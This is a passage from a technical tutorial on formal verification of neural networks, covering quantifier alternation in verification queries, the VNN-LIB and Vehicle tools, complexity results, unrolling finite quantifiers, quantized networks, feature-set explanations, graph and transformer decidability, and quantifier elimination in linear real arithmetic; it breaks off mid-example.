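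| Query | x in [0,2], property true | x in [0,3], property false | When the answer is conclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| f(x, u) > 1 | SAT, e.g. x = 2, u = 0 | SAT, e.g. x = 2, u = 0 | UNSAT proves the property |
| f(x, u) ≤ 1 | SAT, e.g. x = 0, u = 0 | SAT, e.g. x = 0, u = 0 | UNSAT refutes the property |

Both queries return SAT on both ranges, possibly with identical values, so the two answers do not distinguish a case where the property is true from one where it is false.

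The queries are still useful as quick preliminary tests. If x ranges over [0, 1], the violation query is UNSAT, so every correction works and the property holds. If x ranges over [2.5, 3], the success query is UNSAT because at least 1.5 always remains, so the property fails. The alternation matters only when both queries are SAT, meaning that some corrections work and others do not.

This usually happens in realistic problems. For a control barrier function, the violation query would report any state in which some permitted control input leads out of the safe region. It would report a car near the edge of a road because the car can steer off the road, but this is not a defect if the car can also steer back.

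Dropping the inner "for all" from an ∃∀ property causes the opposite error. The backdoor question is whether some patch τ forces class j on every image. Without the "for all", the question is only whether some patch and some image together give class j. Any image that the network already puts in class j satisfies this condition when τ equals the image's own pixels in the patch area, so the solver would report a trigger even in a clean network.

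### What the query language can express

The tools' input languages have the same limit. VNN-LIB, the common format for network verifiers, originally accepted a subset of QF_LRA. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) points out that the format supports only satisfaction queries, so whoever writes a "for all" property has to negate it by hand.

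*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds the format with a formal grammar, a type system and a mathematical definition of what each query means, and encodes the whole standard in the proof assistant Agda to check its consistency. A query can now constrain hidden layers and involve several networks or several copies of one network, so users no longer have to merge two copies into one file to state monotonicity or global robustness. But assertions are still quantifier-free. They consist of comparisons between arithmetic expressions, joined by "and" and "or".

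The violation query for the small network looks like this in the new format, after a line that gives the version:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(assert (and (>= X[0] 0.0) (<= X[0] 2.0)))
(assert (and (>= X[1] 0.0) (<= X[1] 1.0)))
(assert (> Y[0] 1.0))
```

X[0] is the disturbance x and X[1] is the correction u. The file's grammar has no way to distinguish their roles. The word "real" means the solver may treat the network as a function on exact real numbers, even though the deployed network rounds.

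Roy and colleagues define the meaning of a query as a function that takes the networks and returns "true" exactly when some assignment to the declared inputs satisfies all the assertions. Every query therefore has a single block of existential quantifiers, which covers every input of every network in the query. A solver must return either "unsatisfiable" or one concrete value for each declared input. Extra network copies and hidden layers let users state more properties with this one block, but they do not add a second block.

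### How the Vehicle compiler detects alternation

Vehicle's language has both "forall" and "exists", so its compiler has to deal with alternation explicitly. *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* lists only two restrictions on expressiveness compared with full first-order logic, one of which is a ban on nested alternation. The paper attributes this ban to solvers and VNN-LIB, which support only satisfiability queries.

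The compiler makes this check during translation. If the property starts with "exists", the compiler turns the body into queries. If it starts with "forall", the compiler negates the body, treats the quantifier as "exists", and records that the final answer must be reversed. It pushes each "not" inwards to the comparisons, so, for example, "not (x ≥ 7 and y < 3)" becomes "x < 7 or y ≥ 3". A further "exists" inside the body adds variables to the search, but a "forall" there raises an AlternatingQuantifiersError.

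For the small network, the compiler starts from "forall x, exists u, f(x, u) ≤ 1" (leaving out the ranges). It negates this to get "exists x, forall u, f(x, u) > 1" and stops with an error at "forall u". The backdoor question already starts with "exists", so the compiler doesn't negate it, and stops with an error at the inner "forall x".

The check comes after this rewriting, so users cannot avoid it by rewording the specification. *Verifying a specification*, in Vehicle's manual, gives an example that uses only "forall". In corrected notation, it states that for all y, it is not the case that for all x, f(x) ≠ y. The inner "not forall" means "exists", so this is surjectivity again, and Vehicle rejects it. According to the manual, alternation is a logical property of a formula, not a syntactic one, and Vehicle's type system helps users find its source.

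The published algorithm does not, however, test whether the inner variable really depends on the outer one. Take

∀x (P(x) ∧ ∃y Q(y)).

In ∀x (P(x) ∧ ∃y Q(y)), the "exists" is inside the "forall", so the algorithm as written raises the error even though Q does not mention x. Moving ∃y Q(y) outside the "forall" gives the equivalent formula (∀x P(x)) ∧ (∃y Q(y)), which the compiler accepts. An error can therefore mean that the formula needs rewriting, and users should check for this before concluding that the compiler cannot handle the property.

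Vehicle's documentation has not always agreed with the compiler paper on how quantifiers may be combined. The older *Quantifiers* page had the stricter rule described in the previous section, which bans the two quantifiers even side by side, and Vehicle version 0.16.1 still came with this rule. But the verification page of an older Vehicle manual already accepted a property of the form (∀x P(x)) ∧ (∃y Q(y)). The newest *Quantifiers* page has dropped the stricter rule, and the verification page for version 0.26.1 excludes only nesting, which agrees with the paper and is the rule to follow today.

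The newest *Quantifiers* page also lists how well each of Vehicle's targets supports quantifiers over infinite sets. It describes verification as "partially supported", but training and four theorem provers (Agda, Rocq, Imandra and Isabelle) as fully supported. So the language can state an alternating property and pass it to a theorem prover, where a person can try to prove it, but a network verifier cannot check it automatically.

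### Decidable, but probably harder

Automated reasoning can still handle alternation in linear real arithmetic. The theory is decidable with all its quantifiers, which means that some algorithm gives the correct answer for every sentence after finitely many steps. Quantifier elimination is one such method, and some general-purpose SMT solvers accept quantified formulas directly. Alternation changes the amount of work required in the worst case, which complexity theory describes by sorting problems into classes.

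The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. NP contains the problems where every "yes" has a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. In coNP, every "no" has such a certificate. A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and every other problem in NP translates into it in polynomial time. If P and NP differ, no polynomial-time algorithm solves an NP-complete problem. Most researchers believe that they differ, but nobody has proved it.

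The ordinary one-block query about a ReLU network is NP-complete. It is in NP because a short certificate can list which neurons are active and which side of each remaining "or" holds. Fixing these choices leaves only linear constraints, which linear programming can check in polynomial time.

To see why the query is as hard as anything in NP, take the problem of finding truth values that satisfy a Boolean formula such as

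(p ∨ q) ∧ (¬p ∨ ¬q).

Give each Boolean variable a network input in [0,1], with 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". Replace p by the expression 1 − p, which is at most 0 only if p = 1, and replace ¬p by p, which is at most 0 only if p = 0. Then replace each "or" by a minimum and each "and" by a maximum:

g(p, q) = max( min(1 − p, 1 − q), min(p, q) ).

A few ReLU neurons can compute a maximum or a minimum, so g is a ReLU network. Its output is at most 0 exactly when both brackets of the formula contain a true literal. Values strictly between 0 and 1 do not help, because they make neither p nor ¬p count as true. A verifier that can decide whether g's output can be at most 0 can therefore decide whether the formula is satisfiable, and the same construction works for formulas of any size.

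Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is hard even for networks with one hidden layer and several outputs. Froese and colleagues later showed that it remains hard with a single output, for any set of permitted inputs that contains an open region. A single ReLU layer is therefore enough to make the problem hard, even without complicated input constraints.

### The polynomial hierarchy

The polynomial hierarchy extends NP and coNP to problems with more quantifier blocks. Its first level consists of NP, for questions of the form "does some x satisfy the condition?", and coNP, for questions of the form "does every x satisfy the condition?". The second level has one class for ∃∀ questions ("is there an x such that the condition holds for every y?") and one for ∀∃ questions ("does every x have a y for which the condition holds?"). The lengths of x and y must be polynomial in the input size,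 and the condition must be checkable in polynomial time. Each further quantifier block adds a level.

Equivalently, the second level consists of the problems an NP search can solve if it can call a solver for NP problems and each call counts as one step. Checking the candidate x = 3 above took such a call, to show that no correction works. Most researchers expect each level to contain problems that the levels below do not, but this is also unproved.

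In *Real Addition and the Polynomial Hierarchy*, Sontag (1985) showed that deciding sentences of linear real arithmetic with k quantifier blocks is complete for the k-th level of this hierarchy. This means the problem belongs to that level and is as hard as any problem there. Quantifying over the infinitely many real numbers is no harder than quantifying over short strings of bits because linear formulas can only compare weighted sums, so for a fixed number of blocks it is enough to consider fractions with a limited number of digits. *Computing over the reals with addition and order* (Cucker and Koiran, 1994) established a related equivalence, between quantifying over the reals and quantifying over just 0 and 1, for an abstract machine that computes with real numbers.

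Sontag's theorem concerns arbitrary formulas, but a small change to the construction above carries the hardness over to networks. Consider the Boolean statement "for all p there exists q with (p ∨ q) ∧ (¬p ∨ ¬q)", which is true because q can be the opposite of p. Treat q as before, but replace p by ½ − p and ¬p by p − ½:

h(p, q) = max( min(½ − p, 1 − q), min(p − ½, q) ).

The corresponding network property is

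for all p in [0,1] there exists q in [0,1] with h(p, q) ≤ 0.

Choosing q = 1 at p = 0.3 or q = 0 at p = 0.8 gives h = 0. The universal variable needs a different encoding because p now ranges over all of [0,1], and there must be a suitable q for every value. With the threshold at ½, values below it count as false and values above it as true, so the values between 0 and 1 add no constraints beyond those at 0 and 1. At exactly ½, both p and ¬p count as true, which only makes a suitable q easier to find.

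The same translation works for every Boolean statement of this ∀∃ form, and deciding those statements is complete for the ∀∃ class on the second level. The correction property has the form "for all x there exists u with f(x, u) at most some threshold". Deciding whether a property of this form holds for an arbitrary ReLU network is therefore at least as hard as deciding those Boolean statements. It is also no harder than that class, because Wurm proved that the neurons' variables can be added to the inner quantifier block without creating a new one, and Sontag's theorem then puts the property on the second level.

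The "cannot" in this section's heading refers to running time. Every sentence of linear real arithmetic is either true or false, so it has a quantifier-free equivalent, 0 ≤ 0 if true and 0 ≥ 1 if false. The hard part is finding out which. If a polynomial-time translation could turn every ∀∃ property of a ReLU network into an ordinary satisfiability query, the whole ∀∃ class would lie in NP. That class includes every coNP problem, as the special case in which the existential variables don't matter, so NP and coNP would coincide and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its first level. Unless that happens, any general translation into one query takes more than polynomial time on some properties, often because the formula grows.

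### When the number of alternations is unlimited

The known lower bounds are much stronger when the number of alternations is unbounded. Fischer and Rabin (1974) proved in *Super-Exponential Complexity of Presburger Arithmetic* that every decision procedure for real addition needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some constant c > 0, on some sentences of length n for infinitely many n. This exponential bound holds even for nondeterministic procedures, which can guess certificates. Unlike the results above, it does not depend on an unproved assumption such as P ≠ NP.

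*On Time-Space Classes and Their Relation to the Theory of Real Addition* (Bruss, 1978) sharpened the bound by proving that a procedure needs either exponential memory, 2^(εn), or nondeterministic time of 2^(εn²), again for infinitely many n and some constant ε > 0.

These bounds rely on sentences whose number of alternations grows with their length. Network properties, including all the alternating ones in the previous section, have at most two quantifier blocks, and a larger network makes the formula longer without adding blocks. The relevant benchmark is therefore the second level of the hierarchy rather than the Fischer–Rabin bound.

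### Two properties with different outcomes

A quantifier prefix sets an upper limit on worst-case difficulty. Some network properties reach the limit and others stay well below it.

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) proved in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* that, for multilayer ReLU networks with binary inputs, deciding whether a minimum sufficient reason exists (the explanation from the previous section that fixes at most k input features) is complete for the ∃∀ class on the second level. The same question takes polynomial time for a single-layer perceptron, which computes one weighted sum and compares it with a threshold. The worst case for such a model comes from setting each unfixed feature separately to its worst value, so the inner "for all" is easy to check.

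For networks with one hidden layer and one output, the ∀∃ formula for surjectivity reduces to two ordinary queries without alternation. This puts the problem in NP, lower in the polynomial hierarchy than its ∀∃ form suggests. Froese and colleagues proved that it is also NP-hard, which makes it as hard as ordinary verification.

In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) extended the analysis to deeper networks and studied whether the problem is easy when there are few inputs. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions on which it is linear, and an algorithm can go through these regions one by one. With d inputs, ℓ layers and at most n neurons in each hidden layer, the number of regions is at most of the order of n^((ℓ−1)d). For one hidden layer of 100 neurons, this bound is around 10⁴ with two inputs and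 10²⁰ with ten.

This brute-force method is close to the best possible in the worst case. For any fixed number of layers, two or more, deciding surjectivity takes time that grows at least like n raised to a multiple of d. This bound assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption that solving Boolean formulas with three literals per clause takes exponential time. The same lower bound holds for positivity, the one-block question of whether the network can output a value above 0. So in this comparison, the formula with an alternation is no harder than the one without.

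Surjectivity is even easier to decide for networks with a single input, taking polynomial time at any depth, while deciding positivity is NP-hard if the depth is unlimited. A continuous function on the real line with finitely many linear pieces is surjective exactly when it is unbounded above and below, which depends only on its leftmost and rightmost pieces. But a positive output can occur on any piece between them, and a deep network can have exponentially many pieces. With two inputs, deciding surjectivity is also NP-hard if the depth is unlimited.

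The contrast between these two properties is a reason to look for special structure before assuming that a problem is as hard as its quantifier prefix suggests. Surjectivity has such structure, because a continuous network with one output takes every value between any two that it reaches. The correction property has none in general, because a ReLU network can encode an arbitrary Boolean formula, as the functions g and h show.

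### Worst cases and typical networks

These hardness results describe how the computation needed grows with network size in the worst case. The proofs use networks built to encode Boolean formulas or graphs, and training might never produce anything similar. Solvers could therefore still be fast on most networks that people want to verify. The best evidence for this comes from ordinary verification, where Reluplex answered many ACAS Xu queries despite the enormous number of possible neuron states. Vehicle's manual also states that verification is NP-complete but that performance in common cases "can be surprisingly good".

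A complexity class does not capture the factors that, according to the manual, affect running time: the number of queries a property produces, the size and shape of the network, and how close the network comes to violating the property. Networks with a few wide layers tend to be easier than those with many narrow ones. Properties that clearly hold or clearly fail are quick to check, and the slow cases lie near the boundary between the two.

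An alternating property can be easy to settle when a suitable response is known in advance. For the correction property for f, an engineer who already has a controller may know such a response, and checking it is an ordinary one-block problem. Conversely, a single-block query on a large network can run out of time, so the number of quantifiers does not predict which of two particular problems will finish first.

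There is little systematic evidence about how often alternating properties of trained networks are easy to decide. The annual verifier competition provides no running times for them, because its benchmarks are written in VNN-LIB, which cannot express them. Assuming that the polynomial hierarchy does not collapse, no efficient method works for every network, but the networks people train in practice may be easier than the worst case.

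## Bounded quantifiers and inputs of fixed size

A satisfiability solver fails on alternating quantifiers only when the inner quantifier ranges over infinitely many values. If the range is finite, a compiler can write the formula out once for each value and drop the quantifier. How much this helps depends on the number of values and on which of three situations "bounded" describes.

| The quantifier ranges over | Example | Number of values | What the compiler does |
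|---|---|---|---|
| indices or listed data points | for all i in {0, …, 9} | finite | writes out every case |
| a real interval | for all x in [0,2] | infinite | keeps x as a real variable |
| inputs of a fixed shape | for all 28×28 images | infinite | introduces 784 real variables |

The interval [0,2] contains infinitely many values, so no finite formula can list them all. Its endpoints help a solver compute bounds on neurons, but they don't reduce quantifier alternation.

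When the input shape is fixed, "for all images" can be written as a single block of universal quantifiers with one real variable per pixel, or 784 variables for a 28×28 greyscale image. The size must be known in advance because no single list of variables covers images of every size.

### Unrolling finite quantifiers

Writing out every case is called unrolling. "For all" becomes a chain of "and", and "there exists" becomes a chain of "or". In Vehicle's specification language, the type `Index 3` contains the positions 0, 1 and 2, so the compiler turns

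```
forall (i : Index 3) . 0 <= x ! i <= 1
```

into

```
0 <= x ! 0 <= 1 and 0 <= x ! 1 <= 1 and 0 <= x ! 2 <= 1
```

where `x ! i` is entry i of x. The keyword `in` does the same for a list of data points. A property of every x in a list of three numbers becomes three statements, one per number.

Vehicle bans mixing "forall" and "exists" only over infinite domains, and this restriction to infinite domains matters even for ordinary specifications. An example in its documentation has a network f with 10×10 inputs and the property that, for all x, if every entry of x lies in [0,1], then the first output is positive. The condition on the entries is a "for all" on the left of an implication, so moving it to the front of the formula turns it into "there exists" and gives the property the form ∀x ∃i ∃j, where i and j index the entries of x. Since i and j take only ten values each, the compiler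 replaces the quantifiers over them with 100 range conditions, and only the ∀ over the 100 real entries of x remains.

Finite quantifiers of both kinds also appear when a formula describes a maximum. The number l is the maximum of p₁, …, p_m if it equals at least one of them and is at least as large as all of them:

(l = p₁ ∨ … ∨ l = p_m) ∧ (l ≥ p₁ ∧ … ∧ l ≥ p_m).

*ConstraintFlow* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2024) uses this encoding to check the rules by which verifiers compute bounds on neurons. The tool generates the formula for m neurons and passes it to the SMT solver Z3. Some rules work backwards through the network, and the tool cannot unroll the steps because their number depends on the architecture, which it isn't given. The programmer instead supplies an invariant, a condition that should hold after every step. The tool checks that the invariant holds at the start and that one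 further step preserves it.

Unrolling k nested quantifiers over n positions each produces n^k instances, so the formula grows quickly as quantifiers are nested. A statement about every pixel of a 28×28 image needs two indices and has 28² = 784 instances. A statement about every pair of pixels needs four indices and has 614,656 instances, and one about every triple has about 482 million.

Instances also differ in size. An instance that compares numbers already in the formula adds a line or two, while one that applies the network to a new unknown input adds a whole copy of the network, with its own neurons and possible case splits. If the input is a listed data point, no copy is needed, because running the network gives the output.

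### A finite set of corrections

Suppose the correction in the small network f(x, u) = ReLU(x − u) can only be off or on, so u is 0 or 1:

for all x in [0,2] there exists u in {0,1} with f(x, u) ≤ 1.

Unrolling "there exists u" gives

for all x in [0,2]: f(x, 0) ≤ 1 ∨ f(x, 1) ≤ 1.

The alternation is gone, and the negation is an ordinary satisfiability query:

0 ≤ x ≤ 2 ∧ f(x, 0) > 1 ∧ f(x, 1) > 1.

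The encoding requires two copies of the network, one for each value of u, with the same input x. The first copy computes z₀ = ReLU(x) and the second computes z₁ = ReLU(x − 1). z₁ exceeds 1 only if x exceeds 2, which is outside the range, so the query is UNSAT and the property holds. If x may go up to 3, the solver can return the counterexample x = 3, where z₀ = 3 and z₁ = 2.

Two runs of the network are enough to confirm this counterexample, whereas the same check took a complete verification run when u could be any number in [0,1].

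The two copies must share x. Suppose the requirement is instead that for every x in [0.5, 2], some u in {0,1} brings the output between 0.5 and 1.5. This is true, since u = 0 works up to x = 1.5 and u = 1 works from there on. Two separate queries would find that u = 0 fails at x = 2 and that u = 1 fails at x = 1, which would wrongly suggest that the requirement is false. Only the joint query checks whether both values of u fail at the same x.

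A finite set can also replace an interval when proving a property, but not when refuting it. Since 0 and 1 both lie in [0,1], the UNSAT answer above also proves the original property with u in [0,1]. A SAT answer would not refute that property. For example, the requirement that for every x in [1,2] some u gives f(x, u) = 1 holds with u in [0,1] but fails with u in {0,1}. At x = 1.5, u = 0 and u = 1 give outputs 1.5 and 0.5, and the value that works is u = 0.5. When this happens, some procedures add a suitable value of u to the set and try again.

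The query needs one copy of the network for each choice of u. When u has several components, the number of choices is the product of the number of settings for each component. Three control inputs with ten settings each therefore require 1,000 copies. If the network has 300 hidden neurons, the query contains 300,000 ReLU constraints.

### Pixel grids and quantized networks

An 8-bit greyscale pixel takes one of 256 integer levels, so there are 256^784, or about 10^1888, different 28×28 images. In principle, "for all images" is therefore a finite conjunction, but it is far too long to write down. Even if each pixel of a given image may change by at most one level, up to 3^784 images remain, or about 10^374, which is still too many to list.

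Verifiers therefore treat each pixel as a real number in an interval instead. The resulting box contains all the stored images, so an UNSAT answer covers them too. A SAT answer may be a point between the grid levels, which no image file can store.

Rounding inside the network is harder to ignore. A quantized network computes with low-precision integers, often of 4 to 8 bits, to save memory and time. Each layer computes a weighted sum, divides it by a power of two, rounds down, and clips the result to a fixed range. This turns the two straight pieces of ReLU into a staircase whose number of steps grows exponentially with the number of bits. A property that holds for the idealised network may also fail for the quantized one. Exact verifiers for quantized networks therefore often replace real arithmetic with the theory of bit-vectors, which describes machine integers of a fixed length.

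*Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020) proved that verifying quantized networks against bit-vector specifications is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. It includes the polynomial hierarchy, and one of its hardest problems is deciding whether a Boolean formula with any number of quantifier alternations is true.

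The proof encodes those alternations in long bit-vectors. For example, in the Boolean statement "for all p there exists q with (p ∨ q) ∧ (¬p ∨ ¬q)", the variable p has two possible values, which the vector 01 lists. A second vector, 10, lists the correct response q for each value. Evaluating the formula bit by bit on 01 and 10 gives 11, so it is true in both cases. With k universal variables there are 2^k cases, so the vectors need 2^k bits. The network outputs a fixed vector for each universal variable and derives the vectors for the existential variables from its inputs. The specification requires the formula to be true at every position, so finding a suitable input amounts to finding all the responses at once.

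This is unrolling again, with the cases side by side in one vector. The problem description stays short only because it gives the vectors' length in binary, where 2^k takes k + 1 digits.

The theorem therefore has little bearing on 8-bit networks. If the width is fixed at 8 bits, a violating input is a short certificate that we can check by running the network, so deciding whether one exists is in NP. Henzinger and colleagues also point out that their specification language is more expressive than most specifications need, because it allows logical operations on whole vectors. Their upper bound is NEXPTIME, the class of problems where every "yes" has a certificate that an algorithm can check in exponential time. They left the gap between PSPACE and NEXPTIME open.

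They trained a 6-bit classifier for handwritten digits, with hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, and checked its robustness on MNIST images. At the smallest attack radius, their encoding solved all 99 instances, while an earlier encoding solved 92 with the same solver. At four times that radius, their encoding solved 54 of 97 instances and the earlier one solved 1. Most of the gain came from computing bounds first and deleting the branches of the activation function that the bounds rule out. Without this step, the total number of instances solved fell from 318 to 88, out of 391.

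### Searching through sets of features

When the finite choice comes first, the verifier can check each value in a separate query instead of putting several copies of the network in one. The statement "there exists u in {0,1} such that for all x in [0,2], f(x, u) ≤ 1" splits into two ordinary properties, one for each u. The query for u = 0 returns SAT, for instance with the counterexample x = 2. The query for u = 1 returns UNSAT, so the statement is true.

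The feature-set explanations described earlier have the same form. A set S of features is sufficient if fixing them at their values in x* guarantees the class. A 28×28 image has 2^784 sets of pixels, far too many to test. But fixing one more pixel only removes inputs from consideration, so a sufficient set stays sufficient when pixels are added. A search can use this to skip nearly all the sets.

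Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, start from the standard algorithm:

1. Let S contain all n features.
2. Pick a feature that the algorithm has not yet tested and ask the verifier whether S without it is still sufficient.
3. If so, remove the feature from S. Otherwise keep it.
4. Repeat until the algorithm has tested every feature once.

Each test is a single-block "for all" query. The search needs only one pass, and therefore n queries, because a feature that was indispensable when S was larger remains indispensable after S shrinks.

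The result is minimal, meaning that no feature can be dropped from it, but another sufficient set may have fewer features. For example, suppose a network takes three inputs in [0,1], computes max(x₁, min(x₂, x₃)), and assigns the class "yes" if the result is at least 1. For the input x* = (1, 1, 1), fixing x₁ alone guarantees "yes", and so does fixing x₂ and x₃ together. The algorithm ends with {x₂, x₃} if it tests x₁ first, and with {x₁} if it tests x₁ last. Barceló and colleagues showed that finding the smallest set is complete for the ∃∀ class. The greedy search avoids that difficulty by finding only a minimal set.

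The queries take most of the time, so Bassan and colleagues run them on a smaller network. They merge neurons that behave similarly and have the smaller network output intervals that contain the original network's outputs. Any set of features that is sufficient for the smaller network is then sufficient for the original. If a query finds a counterexample, they run it on the original network. If the class changes there too, the feature has to stay in the explanation. Otherwise they split some of the merged neurons and try again. The final explanation is the same as the standard algorithm's.

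| Images | Mean time, standard | Mean time, merged | Pixels left at timeout, standard | Pixels left at timeout, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 207.80 s | 121.95 s | 408.7 | 204.4 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 1,838.2 s | 1,180.5 s | 448.7 | 308.2 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 23,504 s | 10,235 s | 502.4 | 230.6 |

The timeouts were 100, 1,000 and 10,000 seconds. Even with merging, explaining one traffic sign took almost three hours on average. The sets found by Anchors and SIS, two faster methods that rely on sampling, were sufficient in at most a quarter of cases.

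Removing several features at once also saves time, but testing features one at a time does not show that they can be removed together. In the example with three inputs, each feature is dispensable if the other two stay fixed, but freeing all three allows the input (0, 0, 0), which gives "no". *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) solves this with linear bounds. For each competing class, it computes an upper bound on that class's lead over the correct class. If the bound is tight enough, it is negative at x*. Freeing a pixel raises the bound by at most a known amount. If the bound starts at −3 and three pixels can add 1, 1 and 1.5, it guarantees that freeing any two of them is safe, but not all three. Freeing as many pixels as possible while keeping every bound negative is a knapsack problem. Because the bounds are conservative, the method can keep pixels that an exact verifier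 would remove, so an exact search can follow.

Exact searches can also test pixels in batches. Boumazouza and colleagues describe an earlier tool, VeriX+, that finds runs of dispensable pixels by repeatedly halving the remaining set. This gives the same result as testing pixels one by one but takes fewer solver calls. As *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) observes, the queries in such a search form a tree. They differ only in which features they fix. Fixing more features narrows the set of possible inputs, so a combination of neuron states that is impossible in one query is also impossible in every stricter one. A verifier can therefore reuse these conflicts instead of finding them again.

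### Graphs of any size

All the methods so far assume that the number of input variables is known. Some networks accept inputs of any size, and for them even a problem with a single "there exists" can be undecidable.

A message-passing network takes a graph whose nodes each have a vector of numbers, such as a molecule with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. For each node, a layer adds up the neighbours' vectors, and a ReLU network computes the node's new vector from that sum and the node's old vector. After the last layer, a graph classifier adds up the vectors of all the nodes and computes one output from the total.

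For a fixed graph, the computation is an ordinary ReLU network whose inputs are the node vectors. For graphs with at most ten nodes, a verifier could in principle try every possible set of edges, although there are 2^45 (about 35 trillion) of them for exactly ten nodes. Without a size limit, a verifier that tries ever larger graphs will find one with the required output if one exists, but otherwise it will run forever.

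Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks*, proved that it is undecidable whether a given graph classifier outputs 0 on some graph. Their proof starts from Post's Correspondence Problem, a puzzle about tiles with one word on top and one below. A solution lines up copies of the tiles so that the top and bottom rows spell the same word. With the tiles aab/aa, b/abb and ba/bb, the sequence 1, 3, 1, 2 works, because both rows read aabbaaabb. No algorithm can decide for every set of tiles whether a solution exists, because there is no computable limit on the length of the shortest solution.

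Sälzer and Lange encode a solution as a graph. One chain of nodes spells the top row, another spells the bottom row, and further nodes and edges mark where tiles begin. Whether the graph is a correct solution depends only on linear conditions on each node and its neighbours and on a few sums over the whole graph. A message-passing network can check all of this and output 0 exactly when the solution is correct. A verifier for such networks could therefore solve the tile puzzle, which no algorithm can do. The argument works even if no node has more than four neighbours, and it also rules out verifying robustness over graphs of unlimited size.

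The result is different for node classifiers, which read their output from a single node. With two layers, information from more than two edges away never reaches that node. If each node has at most four neighbours, a tree with at most 17 nodes can reproduce everything that affects the output. There are finitely many such trees, and each gives one ordinary query about a ReLU network. Verification is therefore decidable even though the graph may be arbitrarily large. This no longer holds if the specification can require a node connected to all the others, because the computation at that node can then check the whole graph.

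### Texts of any length

A transformer encoder reads a sequence of symbols and uses attention to let each position take in information from others. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, ask whether there is any sequence that a given encoder accepts. Their answers depend on what is bounded:

| Restriction | Is there an accepted sequence? |
|---|---|
| none | undecidable |
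| number of bits grows with the logarithm of the length | undecidable |
| length at most n, with n written in unary | NP-complete |
| length at most n, with n written in binary | NEXPTIME-complete |
| fixed number of bits, position encoding repeats | decidable, in NEXPTIME |
| fixed number of bits, any position encoding | decidable, NEXPTIME-hard |

The undecidability proof uses the problem of filling a triangle of any size with tiles, given rules about which tiles may be neighbours and which come first and last. A sequence lists the tiles row by row. Two layers of the encoder compute the row and column of every position, a third compares each tile with its neighbours, and a fourth collects the results. This construction works even with logarithmic precision, because the numbers involved grow only polynomially with the length of the sequence.

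A length limit makes the problem decidable because it leaves finitely many sequences. The two rows for this case differ only in whether the limit is written in unary or binary, which changes the size of the problem description. In unary, a limit of n takes n strokes, so a sequence of length n is a short certificate. A limit of 1,000 takes only ten digits in binary, so the certificate can be exponentially long compared with the problem description.

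Fixed precision has a similar effect. With b bits, an encoder can represent at most 2^b different numbers, which limits how well its attention can distinguish positions. Sälzer and colleagues show that some stretch of any very long accepted sequence can be removed without changing the output. So if the encoder accepts any sequence, it accepts one of at most exponential length, and the search can stop at that length.

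Transformers used in practice run at fixed precision and accept a limited number of symbols, so questions about them are decidable in principle. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 symbols and a limit of 1,000 symbols per input, there are about 10^4699 sequences of the maximum length, and enumerating them is as infeasible as enumerating images. The theorems do not rule out verifiers that sometimes fail to reach an answer, and existing tools for transformers are of this kind. The undecidability and hardness proofs also assume "hardmax" attention, which reads only from the positions with the highest score. Sälzer and colleagues leave open whether the proofs carry over to softmax, the smooth version that transformers commonly use.

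## How quantifiers are eliminated in linear real arithmetic

Quantifier elimination (QE) replaces a formula with an equivalent one that has no quantifiers. In linear real arithmetic, it can remove a quantifier over a real interval, which unrolling cannot do. For example, given the small network f(x, u) = ReLU(x − u), the condition "there exists u in [0,1] with f(x, u) ≤ 1" is equivalent to x ≤ 2, which a satisfiability solver can use directly. Several algorithms can eliminate the quantifiers from any formula of linear real arithmetic, but the formulas they return can be very large.

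### What elimination means

A theory admits quantifier elimination if every formula in it has an equivalent without quantifiers, one that is true for exactly the same values of the free variables. *Using Quantifier Elimination to Enhance the Safety Assurance of Deep Neural Networks* (Ren, Chandrasekar and Murugesan, 2019) describes quantifier elimination as a way of reducing dimensions, because it removes the quantified variables and leaves only a condition on the others. Eliminating "there exists" projects the solution set onto the remaining variables. Here, x ≤ 2 describes the projection onto the x-axis of all pairs (x, u) with 0 ≤ u ≤ 1 and f(x, u) ≤ 1.

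If all of a formula's variables are quantified, eliminating the quantifiers leaves only "true" or "false". Ren and colleagues therefore regard SMT solving as a special case of elimination, because φ(x₁, …, xₙ) is satisfiable exactly when ∃x₁ … ∃xₙ φ reduces to "true". Eliminating only some of the variables gives a condition on the rest, whereas a solver returns a single point.

Some theories need a richer language before quantifiers can be eliminated. Over the integers, ∃x (y = 2x) means that y is even, which no finite combination of linear comparisons can express. *A Survey of Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (2016) notes that integer arithmetic needs an extra predicate for divisibility by constants. Over the reals, the same formula is true for every y, because x can be y/2.

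An algorithm only needs a way to remove "there exists" from in front of a quantifier-free formula. "For all u, P" is equivalent to "there is no u for which P fails", or ¬∃u ¬P, so the algorithm negates P, removes the "there exists", and negates the result. If there are several quantifiers, it removes the innermost one first. The next quantifier is then in front of a quantifier-free formula and can be removed the same way.

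### Substituting from an equality

The easiest case is a variable with a known value. If t is an expression that does not contain u, then

∃u (u = t ∧ P(u)) is equivalent to P(t).

An equation such as 3u = x + 1 also works after division by 3. Loos and Weispfenning (1993), in *Applying Linear Quantifier Elimination*, point out that ∀u (u = t → P(u)) is also equivalent to P(t), and that P may be non-linear. This equivalence is why a neuron's variable could be bound by either quantifier.

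In the worked example, the condition on x with the neuron written out is

∃u ∃s ∃z (0 ≤ u ≤ 1 ∧ s = x − u ∧ ((s ≥ 0 ∧ z = s) ∨ (s ≤ 0 ∧ z = 0)) ∧ z ≤ 1).

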